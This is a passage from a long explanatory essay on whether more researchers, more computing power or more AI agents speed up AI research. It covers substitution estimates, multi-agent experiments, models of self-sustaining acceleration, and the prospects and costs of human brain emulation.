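
They repeated the analysis in several ways. The second estimate stayed near or below zero each time. The first was less stable, falling to 1.49 when they used only the years from 2020 onwards and to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing differently. They describe all the results as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the original estimate was above it, though 0.89 is statistically indistinguishable from 1. At 0.89, ten times the staff would only double research effort, rather than more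 than triple it.

The other data are also rough. The headcounts include people who do no research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. Firms may also have bought more chips because new methods made chips more useful, rather than because chips became cheaper. In that case, the first version would exaggerate how easily researchers and computing power replace each other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

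### How laboratories divide their computing power

The fixed ratio of one to three comes from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Epoch AI examined what are probably the same figures, reported as $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute. The $1 billion was only part of the research cost, because OpenAI had spread that cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch AI assumed it was spread over two years, which makes the real figure $2 billion.

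Epoch AI combined OpenAI's spending on "training" and "research" into $5 billion of research and development, because it isn't known how OpenAI separates the two. It then estimated the cost of the final training runs for released models. The best documented run, for GPT-4.5, cost about $350 million if OpenAI used 60,000 chips for 120 days at $2 per chip per hour, which are all figures within Epoch AI's ranges. Adding the other released models gives the estimate of 10% for final runs.

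The other 90% covers artificial training data and unreleased models as well as experiments, so research compute was about nine times the compute used for final runs, not a third of it. Whitfill and Wu took their training figures from released models, so they probably understated OpenAI's research compute in 2024 by a factor of about 27.

An error of that size would not affect the estimates if it were the same every year, because the equations use logarithms and multiplying all of a firm's research compute by 27 changes only the constant. The estimates would be distorted much more if the ratio of research compute to training compute changed over time. The table shows what happens to the two estimates for the invented laboratory when this ratio also changes.

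| Ratio of research to training compute | σ from raw computing power | σ from full-scale experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 1.3 | 0.86 |
| Stays the same | 2.3 | 0.43 |
| Doubles | 3.3 | 0 |

A change of this size is plausible. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI, yet GPT-5's final training used less computing power than GPT-4.5's. Those figures fall just after the period Whitfill and Wu studied. If the ratio had also been rising before 2024, the true gap between their two estimates would be wider.

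The ratio also differs between companies. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) used stock market listing documents from two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Final runs took 22.6% of research and development compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, compared with 9.6% at OpenAI. Differences between firms that stay the same over time would not affect the estimates of σ either, because each firm has its own constant.

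One possible reason for the difference is that a company behind the leaders can copy what already works and run fewer experiments. MiniMax fits this explanation, but Z.ai doesn't. Much of MiniMax's higher figure also comes from an uncertain estimate for one family of video models, and without them its share would be about 12%. Chips probably sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs may account for a larger share of computation than of spending.

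Heavy spending on experiments is good evidence that laboratories consider them valuable, but it is hard to infer σ from it. A firm could spend 90% of its computing budget on experiments because nothing can replace them, or because they currently cost less than the people who could replace them.

### Earlier evidence from computer vision

Comparing research projects from the same year avoids some of the problems of following firms over time. In *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022) collected data on 151 models, published between 2012 and 2021, that either classified images or located objects in them. They asked whether projects with more computing power or better researchers improved more on the standard results of their time.

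The study measured each paper's research team with a neural network trained on 49,251 machine learning publications. The network used the authors' records to produce a single score that predicted how often other researchers would cite the paper and the prestige of the journal or conference that would publish it. The score combines the number of authors with their quality, so it can't show whether several average researchers can replace one excellent one.

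Across both tasks, doubling computing power was associated with about 11% more progress, doubling the team's score with about 21% more, and doubling both with 34% more. The last figure would correspond to a λ of 0.42. That value applies to a single project and leaves out duplication between teams, but it is one of the few estimates that separate λ from rising difficulty. Teams with more computing power may also have had other advantages that the study did not measure, such as better software.

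Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that a cost-minimizing laboratory would spend 29% to 44% of its budget on computing. In most American science and engineering, equipment takes less than 20% of the budget. Leading AI companies now seem to spend about two thirds of a model's development cost on things other than staff, mainly computing. If computing's share has risen this much while computing became cheaper, σ, the elasticity of substitution between computing and researchers, is probably above 1. But the figures for AI are not directly comparable, because the earlier one is a calculated optimum for published vision research and the later one is an estimate of what companies spend.

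The study's estimates of σ were all close to 1, but it used an approximation that is accurate only near that value. It also counted only the computing power used to train each published model, leaving out earlier experiments. Its result is therefore compatible with researchers being able to replace some computing power in small projects but not large experiments at the frontier.

### If computing power grows more slowly

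The question becomes more pressing if laboratories can no longer increase their chip purchases so quickly. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. No company can sustain that rate of growth for long. The $50 billion probably includes the cost of running models for customers.

Douglas and Verstyuk think their model supports the idea that cheaper computing has been the main driver of AI progress. They point out that AI research can make up for slower improvement in chips by using a larger share of the world's computing power, but only until it uses all of that power. They conclude that the need for highly skilled researchers will grow.

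That conclusion depends on σ. Their equation assumes that σ = 1 and that computing power accounts for only a fifth of research output, so 19% more people could make up for losing half of the computing power. If computing power accounts for two thirds of effort, the laboratory would need four times as many people to make up for the same loss at σ = 1, or 2.4 times as many at σ = 2.58. At σ = 0.5, no number of people would be enough, because effort could never rise above three quarters of its former level.

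### What researchers think

Surveys also provide evidence, since researchers have some idea of what slows their work. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports on the 2024 round of a survey that the organisation has run since 2016. In the 2023 round, it asked participants how much slower AI progress would have been over the previous decade with only half as much of one of five inputs: researchers' effort, the falling cost of computing, work on training data, funding and progress in algorithms.

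On average, participants thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed AI progress most, and that halving researchers' effort or progress in algorithms would have slowed it least. They expected every input to make a substantial difference, but their answers varied widely. Unusually many answered 0% or 100%, which suggests that some misunderstood the question.

The comparison was also uneven. Participants had to imagine half as much effort from researchers, but for computing they had to imagine that costs had fallen half as far on a logarithmic scale. If computing had become 100 times cheaper, they had to imagine that it had become only ten times cheaper, so the same money would have bought a tenth as much by the end of the period. That is a larger cut than losing half of the researchers' effort, so it is not surprising that it seemed worse.

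In an older survey, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), 51.2% of participants expected unlimited computing power to at least double the rate of progress in AI research. The other half apparently expected a smaller effect, which makes sense only if something else soon becomes scarce. At σ = 0.5 and λ = 0.5, with staff accounting for a third of effort, unlimited computing power would make research on methods about 1.7 times as fast. It would also allow much larger training runs immediately, so participants were probably counting the effects of both better methods and bigger models.

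In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt and Eli Lifland, who study how AI could speed up AI research, proposed a thought experiment about a company with the computing power of an ordinary AI laboratory but fewer and slower researchers. If this company would make much slower progress, they suggested, more and faster researchers should bring much faster progress. Otherwise, today's laboratories would have to be exactly at the point where extra labour stops helping, which would be a strange coincidence.

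One reply is that laboratories choose how many people and chips to buy, so they would tend to end up near that point if the two inputs were hard to substitute for each other. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slow company has half as many researchers, each working at a tenth of the normal speed. Its research effort would fall to 58% of the ordinary level at σ = 2.58, to 37% at σ = 1, and to 14% at σ = 0.5. Of these three values, σ = 0.5 is where losing researchers does the most damage and adding them does the least good. Someone who expects the slow company to fail completely therefore has less reason to expect much from a larger staff.

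The reply assumes that laboratories know the best mix of researchers and computing power and can buy it. If a laboratory can't hire as many good researchers as it wants, even at high pay, extra researchers could be worth considerably more than its current spending on staff suggests.

### Can many average researchers replace an exceptional one?

All of these calculations treat researchers as interchangeable, but Tadepalli's comparison of first-year students with Alec Radford suggests that they are not. How much the difference matters depends on the work. Ten competent engineers can prepare data, write software and look after experiments faster than one brilliant engineer, because each engineer's work adds to the total. But when choosing what to try, one very good idea may be worth more than many ordinary ones.

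Suppose each researcher proposes one idea, and the quality of average researchers' ideas follows a normal distribution. If an exceptional researcher's idea is typically two standard deviations better than average, the best idea from 27 average researchers would, on average, be equally good. If it is typically three standard deviations better, it would take about 450 average researchers to match it.

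Those 27 people can replace the exceptional one only if the laboratory can tell which idea is best. If it has to test each idea, it needs 27 experiments instead of one. A researcher with good judgement therefore eases a shortage of computing power that a large average staff would make worse. According to Whitfill and Wu, one way labour could substitute for computing power is for people to design experiments more carefully or choose better ones to run. σ may therefore be higher for a laboratory that hires better researchers than for one that hires more of them.

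The same reasoning helps explain why some AI researchers earn so much. If a researcher's advice made computing 2% more productive, a laboratory that spends $5 billion a year on research compute would gain the equivalent of $100 million a year. A university group that spends $5 million would gain only $100,000 from the same advice.

Exceptional researchers are hard to identify. Among 450 average researchers who each propose one idea, the luckiest will probably have a record that looks exceptional, so a company that hires someone for one famous result may mistake luck for good judgement. Exceptional researchers also depend on colleagues to carry out their ideas and find their mistakes, so a laboratory of only people who choose research directions would achieve little.

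### Meta's hiring drive

Meta spent heavily on AI talent in 2025, after its Llama 4 models disappointed many developers that April. In June it agreed to invest about $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. Meta then recruited researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other rivals, reportedly offering some of them more than $100 million. In October it cut about 600 jobs in its AI division, so it was not simply trying to employ more people. The new laboratory released its first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, followed by other Muse models.

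Even if the Muse models were far better than Llama 4, it would be hard to say how much the new researchers contributed. Meta's capital spending rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, although some of that paid for advertising and other services. The laboratory also had new managers and a new organisation, and Meta could learn from progress elsewhere in the field. Because Llama 4 was a low point, the old team might also have made a better model next.

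Researchers hired from rivals also know what worked at their previous employers. That knowledge can save a company months of experiments, but it helps the company catch up without discovering anything new. Moving researchers between laboratories would do much less for a funder who wanted to speed up the whole field, and might even slow research while the researchers settled in.

### Asking the managers

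An experiment would be far more informative than a case like Meta's. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power, then compare their progress. They admit this would be expensive and suggest using AI systems as cheaper labour. Their cheapest proposal is to survey managers about how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the computing power, and with twice as much of both.

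The three answers would help separate quantities that growth rates can't. If doubling both inputs would make research 41% faster, λ is 0.5. The other two answers indicate σ, which measures how far one input can replace the other. If σ is 1, the separate effects multiply to give the combined one. For example, research might be 1.12 times as fast with double the researchers and 1.26 times as fast with double the computing power, which multiply to 1.41. σ is below 1 if this product is lower than the combined effect, and above 1 if it is higher.

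The table shows the answers managers would give if they knew the truth, assuming a λ of 0.5 and a staff share of one third. The question in the last row is not in the proposal.

| Change | σ = 2.58 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice the researchers | 14% faster | 12% faster | 10% faster |
| Twice the computing power | 28% faster | 26% faster | 22% faster |
| Twice as much of both | 41% faster | 41% faster | 41% faster |
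| Ten times the researchers | 78% faster | 47% faster | 20% faster |

Few managers could tell a 10% improvement from a 14% one, so the proposed questions would probably reveal more about λ than about σ. A question about having ten times as many researchers would separate the possibilities much better, but hardly any manager has seen such an increase without also getting more computing power. Managers who compete for chips may also exaggerate how much they need them. A company could check some of the answers when it opens a new data centre, because its computing power then jumps within a few months while its research staff stays almost the same.

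## Do AI systems that do research face the same diminishing returns?

A laboratory can add researchers by running more copies of an AI model instead of hiring people. Copies need almost no training, so they avoid one of the main drawbacks of expanding a human team. But they can still repeat each other's work and wait for the same experiments. So far, the amount of code they write has risen much faster than the amount of finished work.

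### When the new researchers are copies

Trammell points out that new copies of an AI system can start with the same weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and the same background information as existing ones. They can also read each other's code and experiment logs without years of education. He expects the switch from human to machine researchers to bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together productively, but not to remove the limit on that number.

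Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI systems can do expert-level research at today's running costs, one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Such companies now employ thousands of researchers. If labour were the only input, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make research 32 times as fast at λ = 0.5. If labour accounts for a third of research effort and the supply of experiments stays the same, research would be only 3.2 times as fast at σ = 1 and 1.2 times as fast at σ = 0.5, with the same λ. The supply of experiments might also shrink, because chips running AI researchers can't run experiments at the same time.

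Copies of one model also tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose one copy solves 50 out of 100 problems. If failures were independent, four copies would solve about 94. But suppose no copy can solve 40 of the problems, and each copy has a five-in-six chance of solving each of the other 60. One copy would still solve about 50, but four would solve only about 60, and adding more copies would not raise the total further.

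Trammell considers this lack of variety a severe limitation of current models. He expects it to be temporary, because neural networks are far easier to change than human brains. Further training could eventually make a group of AI systems more varied than a human research team of the same size. A laboratory could also combine models from several companies, although models trained on similar data may share some blind spots.

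Running more copies of an AI system does not shorten a serial step. If a project alternates between a week of planning and a week-long training run, AI researchers that plan instantly would make it twice as fast. Adding a million more would not speed it up further unless they found a way to learn as much from shorter runs.

### Dividing a task among agents

The most systematic evidence on groups of AI systems comes from *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025). They studied agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in steps, use tools and react to what they find. They gave six sets of tasks to nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, each working alone or in a group of up to four agents. They organised the groups in four ways. In the simplest, the agents worked separately and a program joined their answers. In the others, the agents reported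 to a coordinator, discussed the task with each other, or did both.

The table shows results for five of the six sets. The changes are relative to the score of a single agent.

| Task | Score of one agent | Best type of group | Worst type of group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
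| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

On the sixth set, which involved tasks such as system administration, separate agents scored 2% better than one agent and groups with a coordinator scored 19% worse. Across all six sets, the average effect of using a group was almost zero.

Financial analysis suited a group of agents because one could study regulatory news while another read company filings and a third assessed the effect on operations. The Minecraft tasks could not be usefully divided this way. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials into place and crafted the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and a third to craft the wall. Only the third agent's work was necessary, and the messages between the agents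 used up effort that could have gone into the task.

Kim and colleagues also found that extra agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. This pattern is hard to separate from the effect of serial steps, because the Minecraft tasks were both sequential and fairly easy for one agent. A low single-agent score also did not guarantee that groups would help much. Single agents did about as badly at finding information on the web as at financial analysis, but groups helped far less with the web tasks.

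These results don't measure λ, because the experiment limited the total number of reasoning rounds, so each agent in a group got fewer rounds than an agent working alone. The experiment shows what happens when a laboratory divides a fixed budget among more agents, but a laboratory that doubles its agents would normally pay for twice as much computation. The groups were also small, and most of the tasks were much shorter than a research project. The comparison is still a useful measure of how much output agents lose by coordinating, which was more than half for some tasks.

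Anthropic described a larger project in February 2026. Nicholas Carlini, one of its researchers, had 16 copies of its Claude model write a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions for a computer. After nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of about $20,000, they had produced a compiler of roughly 100,000 lines that could compile the kernel of the Linux operating system.

The copies worked well in parallel while the compiler was failing many separate tests, since each could fix a different fault. They got stuck when they tried to compile the Linux kernel, which was effectively one large task. Every copy ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 copies were no more useful than one. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the kernel's files with an existing compiler and the rest, chosen at random, with the new one. Each copy could then look for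 faults in different files.

Carlini's solution is a small example of parallelisation technology, the tools that let more researchers work at once. It relied on a finished compiler to compare with, and researchers working on an unsolved problem would have no equivalent. He also didn't run one copy with the same total budget, so the project doesn't show how much time the other 15 copies saved.

Adding AI agents may not make up for poor choices of experiment. According to the blog post *Karpathy's multi-agent research org experiment*, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave eight agents a chip each and asked them to remove one component from a small language model without making it worse. Four of the agents were versions of Claude and four of OpenAI's Codex. The post concludes that running them in parallel worked but that their scientific judgement was not yet good enough. This is weak evidence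 because it is a second-hand account of an informal trial.

### Trammell's proposed test

A better experiment would increase the number of agents without taking resources away from each one. Trammell proposes giving progressively larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. His example is improving the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Programmers already compete in a "speedrun" to train it to a set level of performance as quickly as possible.

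Every population would start from the same training program, so none would start with a harder problem because of earlier progress. If 100 agents made ten times as much progress as one in a short trial, λ would be about 0.5. If 1,000 agents then did no better than 100, the trial would have reached the cap on usable effort. The experimenters could repeat it with better coordination software to see whether the cap rose. Each agent would need its own supply of computing power, because otherwise the trial would mostly measure the effect of a chip shortage.

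Several groups have run AI agents on NanoGPT, but the experiments they have described measure different things. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, by the AI company Prime Intellect, reports 153 runs with 18 models. Each run used eight chips and lasted up to eight days. The company designed the experiment to compare models and repeated the runs to allow for luck.

Those repeated runs could still provide part of an answer. Comparing the best of two, four and eight runs by the same model would show how much better a larger group of copies does when they never communicate. This would show how much the copies duplicate each other's work, but not how much they would gain by sharing what they learned.

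In an earlier trial, agents used a lot of computation for a modest gain. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), Codex and Claude spent two weeks trying to reduce the number of steps needed to train the model. They carried out about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 chip-hours, which would have cost about $28,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Claude reached 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human baseline of 2,990.

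People also pay a lot for small gains on this problem. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that each further 1% improvement in NanoGPT training costs very roughly $2,500 in human labour. That figure excludes computing costs and isn't directly comparable with the Prime Intellect trial. METR uses it to develop a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which people become more cost-effective than AI agents because the agents have run out of improvements they can find cheaply.

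Tom Cunningham and Manish Shetty compare this pattern to apple picking, where AI systems can reach apples only up to a certain height. More pickers of the same height would clear the lower branches sooner but would not reach any higher. In AI research, extra copies would bring quick gains at first and then very few until a better model is available. Cunningham and colleagues report that many people have informally observed such rapidly diminishing returns.

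The speedrun's history would also suit Trammell's other suggestion, to check whether past improvements depended on each other. METR (2026) classified the speedrun's records by how much expertise each one required and where the idea came from. Some contestants upgraded a software library or imported a known technique. Others invented new methods during the contest that later records may have depended on, such as Muon, which adjusts the model's weights.

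### From code to finished software

Even if AI systems write code faster, later stages of the work may delay the results. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI increased coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. If both figures applied to the same developers, each doubling of coding activity would have come with about 19% more releases.

A release can contain more improvements than before, so the number of releases may understate what developers gained. But people also have to decide whether new code is correct and worth including. He and colleagues (2026) found that the number of pull requests (proposed changes to a program) doubled at one firm, and people still had to review them.

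Suppose a team of ten spends 70% of its time writing code and 30% reviewing it. If AI writes all the code and all ten people review it full time, the team can review 3.3 times as many changes as before. Beyond that point, adding more AI programmers would only lengthen the queue of changes waiting for review. AI systems could also do the reviewing, but only if the team trusts them to find mistakes that other copies of the same model made.

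Research has a similar queue, because if agents propose ten times as many experiments, someone has to choose which ones to run and work out whether the results are real. AI systems can check results against a measurable goal, such as training speed, themselves, so the queue should delay that kind of research less than research whose results need careful interpretation.

### What laboratories report

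Anthropic has reported that AI systems wrote more than 80% of its approved code by May 2026, up from a few percent in January 2025. Chan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's estimate that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic estimated that share by dividing the work into 378 categories and weighting them by the staff time they took.

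Estimates of how much AI raises productivity vary widely. Cunningham and colleagues cite an eightfold rise since 2024 in the lines of code each Anthropic engineer adds per day. Staff at the company estimated that AI made them about four times as productive, while technical workers in a METR survey estimated 1.4 to 2 times. Lines of code can rise much faster than useful output, because people may use cheap AI labour for tasks they would otherwise not bother to do. Self-reports are also unreliable. A 2025 METR trial found that AI tools made experienced programmers slower.

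Anthropic reported that about 30,000 agents were working at once, but it found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index also rose no faster in the period up to September 2026 than in the preceding two years.

Some of the benefit may not have arrived yet. After an agent finds a better method, the laboratory has to test it, combine it with other changes and use it in a training run, which can take three months or more. Most of the agents' contributions since the spring would therefore not be in released models yet.

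The Jones model would also predict steady progress if AI labour were replacing other sources of growth in effort. At a return to research of 1, effort would have to grow ninefold every year, instead of threefold, to double the growth rate permanently. A one-time doubling of productivity would speed up research only temporarily. The lack of a sustained doubling in the growth rate is therefore good evidence against a runaway acceleration so far, but weak evidence that the agents are useless.

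### How much must each better model help?

AI differs from most technologies because better models can do more of the research that produces the next ones. The question is whether this extra labour arrives fast enough to make up for rising difficulty. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if progress keeps speeding up without any more people or chips. In their model, this happens if:

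r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, e is the response of research effort to better models, and c is the response of model capability to better methods. The calculation assumes that r is 1 and bases c on an estimate that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the Epoch index. Doubling research effort therefore eventually adds about 4.5 points. To keep the process going, those points must double effort again, so each point must raise it by about 15%.

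They estimate the actual figure by comparing Claude Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. The newer model scores 16 points higher. If it makes researchers four times as productive, and the older one made no difference, each point has added about 9% to their productivity. At the 15% threshold, 16 points would have raised productivity almost twelvefold.

The 9% is probably too high as an average. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate, and it applies only to people's work, which is one part of the research effort. If labour accounts for a third of effort and σ is 1, making people four times as productive raises effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

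The latest models may still help more than the average suggests. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight of the 16 points, each of those points would have added about 17%. The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. Published estimates of how fast methods improve are compatible with a return of 0.4, which would put the threshold at about 38% per point, and with a return of 2.1, which would put it at only 7%. Comparing 9% with 15% therefore doesn't show which side of the threshold AI research is on.

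Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate e, based on how laboratories spend their money. Older data imply that a model one point better is worth 15% to 30% more copies of the original. If running AI researchers accounts for a tenth of a laboratory's research spending, a one-point improvement raises research effort by only 1.5% to 3%. To reach the 15% threshold, running them would have to account for at least half of that spending. Laboratories publish almost nothing about this share, but it is a more direct measure of what they think AI labour is worth than their employees' impressions.

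The calibration treats capability as a single number, although AI may improve some parts of its own training much more than others. Suppose a training run has two necessary parts that use equal amounts of computing power. If AI improved only one part, until it needed almost no computing power, the whole run would use about half as much as before. Further improvements to that part would save almost nothing, so the acceleration would be temporary. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt.

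They also leave out the money that better models bring in, which companies can spend on more chips and data. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes both this effect and the help that research in one industry gives to others. In a simple simulation, growth becomes explosive within six years if AI fully automates software research and just 5% of research elsewhere. Feedback between industries can therefore make up for diminishing returns within one of them. But the simulation begins with full automation of software research, so it is little help in estimating what another thousand agents would add today.

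### Wider and cheaper AI labour

Tadepalli distinguishes two ways AI systems can improve. They can learn to do more kinds of research task, and they can use less computing power on the tasks they can already do. He finds that research can accelerate without more people or chips only if AI improves fast enough in both ways.

If AI labour only became cheaper, the tasks that still needed people would hold up everything else. In his model, the most that unlimited AI labour could multiply research effort is:

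(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

α is the share of tasks that AI can do, and σ now describes how easily one research task can make up for too little of another. As AI takes over some tasks, human researchers move to the remaining ones. The table shows the limit at his central value of 0.61 for σ, and at zero, where every task is indispensable.

| Share of tasks that AI can do | Limit at σ = 0.61 | Limit at σ = 0 |
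|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2.2 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 5.9 times | 2 times |
| 90% | 370 times | 10 times |

If Anthropic's 26% were the share of tasks AI could do, even unlimited copies would little more than double Anthropic's research effort. At λ = 0.5, that would make research about 1.5 times as fast. The real limit is probably higher, because AI also helps people with much of the other 74%. But this limit may be one reason why 30,000 agents have not transformed the pace of progress.

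If AI could do more tasks but its labour got no cheaper, the same number of chips would be spread across more tasks. A laboratory might automate nearly every task and still run too few AI researchers to speed up its research. Cheaper AI labour increases the number of researchers, as population growth does in ordinary growth models.

Each condition requires a return above 1. The return for cheaper labour is 1.07, the same as Tadepalli's estimate of the return to research. To estimate the return for wider ability, he uses METR's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of its growth to better software rather than more computing power. From the lengths of METR's test tasks, he calculates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work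 that still needs people. These figures give a return of 3.45.

That figure assumes that METR's tasks are a fair sample of AI research. If they are, the full growth of the horizon would shrink the share of work that needs people by about 92% a year. Anthropic's figures imply a much slower decline, from 99% to 74% in five months, or about 50% a year. At that rate, Tadepalli's formula gives a return of 0.96, just below the threshold. Five months of data from one company can't replace his estimate, especially since companies may be slow to hand over work that AI could already do. But the data do suggest that AI's widening ability is less certain to lift the return above the threshold than 3.45 implies.

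To allow for uncertainty, Tadepalli draws 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges in published work. Both returns exceed 1 in 49% of the draws. In another 37%, AI becomes able to do new tasks fast enough, but its labour does not get cheaper fast enough. The reverse is true in 7%, and neither happens fast enough in the remaining 7%.

He warns that 49% is not the probability of a self-sustaining acceleration, because he chose the ranges to cover the available estimates. The more useful result is that the outcome depends heavily on the cost of AI labour. None of the draws in the fifth where efficiency improves most slowly meet both conditions, compared with 85% of those in the fastest fifth. Knowing the true rate of improvement would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all of the other inputs would remove only 24%.

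The model leaves out experimental compute, so its AI researchers never wait for chips to test their ideas. This may make acceleration look easier than it is. Two other simplifications could have the opposite effect. The model never reaches full automation, and if an AI system chooses research directions better than any person, the model counts it only as a cheaper source of ordinary judgement.

Neither Tadepalli nor Cunningham and colleagues account for Trammell's cap on usable effort in their calibrations. Suppose a laboratory could make use of at most 100,000 copies of a model at once. If it was already running that many, a new model that cut the cost of AI labour tenfold would let it save money or run more experiments, but running a million copies would produce no more research than running 100,000.

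## Would more money bring human brain emulation sooner?

A brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a brain's components and their causal dynamics at a chosen level of detail. A model that only imitates behaviour doesn't qualify. For example, a language model trained on someone's diary might copy their style, but it would probably make up an answer if asked about a childhood event missing from the diary. A human brain has 86 billion neurons, and nobody has yet faithfully emulated the brain of any animal, even a worm with about 300 neurons.

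*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. The total is probably no more than 5,000 even with people in overlapping areas of neuroscience, hardware and software. A single donor could therefore multiply the field's budget, but money can speed up some parts of the work much more than others.

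### Where the work stands

To emulate a brain, researchers have to record the activity of neurons in living brains, map the connections between neurons, and build a model that fits both kinds of data. To make a connectome, which is a map of a brain's neurons and their connections, researchers usually cut a dead brain into slices tens of nanometres thick, photograph the slices with electron microscopes, and use software to trace each neuron from slice to slice. People then correct the software's mistakes, a step called proofreading.

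The table combines figures from the report with figures its project lead gives in a companion guide (Schons, in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*).

| Animal | Neurons | Share recorded at once | Wiring | Most advanced models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 300 | About 50% | About ten complete maps | Basic movement |
| Larval zebrafish | 100,000 | 70–80% | Whole brains imaged, proofreading under way | Swimming in response to moving scenes |
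| Fruit fly | 140,000 | About 1% | Two adult brains mapped | Parts of feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1–2% | One cubic millimetre (0.2%), partly proofread | 52,000 neurons of the visual cortex |
| Human | 86 billion | Close to 0% | One cubic millimetre (under 0.0001%), barely proofread | All neurons, greatly simplified |

The recordings are less complete than these percentages imply. The zebrafish recordings sample each neuron only about once a second, although neurons can fire many times a second. Most recordings last minutes or hours, and researchers usually have to hold the animal still.

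Similar caution applies to the human model. Researchers at Fudan University in China ran it on about 14,000 chips, where it took ten hours to reproduce five minutes of brain activity. They estimated the connections from an MRI scan, which is far too coarse to show individual neurons. Their work shows that computers can handle a network of that size, but a faithful emulation would also need the right connections.

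### Funding and forecasts

*State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), a short summary of the project's findings, puts global funding for basic neuroscience at roughly $0.5 billion a year over the past 20 years. Schons's guide gives about $8 billion over the past ten years, or $0.8 billion a year. Both figures can be right if funding averaged only $0.2 billion a year in the decade before that. The totals probably cover selected programmes rather than all basic neuroscience, since the US government's BRAIN Initiative alone received $680 million in 2023.

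Neither figure shows how much goes to brain emulation. If 500 people each cost $200,000 a year, including equipment, the total would be $100 million. Actual spending is probably lower, because 500 is an upper estimate.

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons, the report's project lead, also gives budgets and dates for future emulations. The table adds the more cautious dates from his guide.

| Emulation | Budget | Optimistic date | Cautious date |
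|---|---|---|---|
| Insect or larval fish | About $100 million | In 3–8 years | – |
| Mouse | About $1 billion | Mid-2030s | Mid-2040s to mid-2050s |
| Human | Tens of billions | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s |

Schons warns that the costs for mice and humans could be ten times higher. He expects the first emulations to combine data from many individuals, so they would not reproduce a particular person's memories or personality. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* also expects a human emulation to be a few decades away, but one of the report's authors works at the institute, so this forecast is not independent.

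Schons's optimistic dates already assume generous funding and success at each earlier stage. He gives no date for emulation without that funding, so a donor can't use his forecasts to estimate how many years the money would save.

### Mapping the wiring

Money can speed up mapping more easily than the other tasks, because each microscope can scan a different piece of the same brain. Schons cites a 2023 estimate by the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, that 20 electron microscopes could scan a mouse brain in about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so scanning one would take 240,000 microscope-years with the same equipment. A programme could finish in ten years with 24,000 microscopes and in one year with 240,000.

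Even unlimited microscopes could not reduce the time to a few days, because researchers must first preserve and stain the tissue with chemicals that need time to work. But that delay is short compared with years of scanning. A better reason not to buy 240,000 microscopes is that faster methods may soon make them obsolete. In expansion microscopy, for example, researchers embed tissue in a gel that swells to about 20 times its original size, so cheaper light microscopes can show details that used to require an electron microscope. Researchers can also label particular proteins, which electron microscopes mostly can't distinguish.

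Proofreading has been a larger expense than imaging. The Wellcome Trust estimated that imaging a mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and proofreading it $7–21 billion. Schons argues that better software has changed this. Google's PATHFINDER can reportedly proofread 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, which he calculates is 84 times as fast as the Wellcome estimate assumed.

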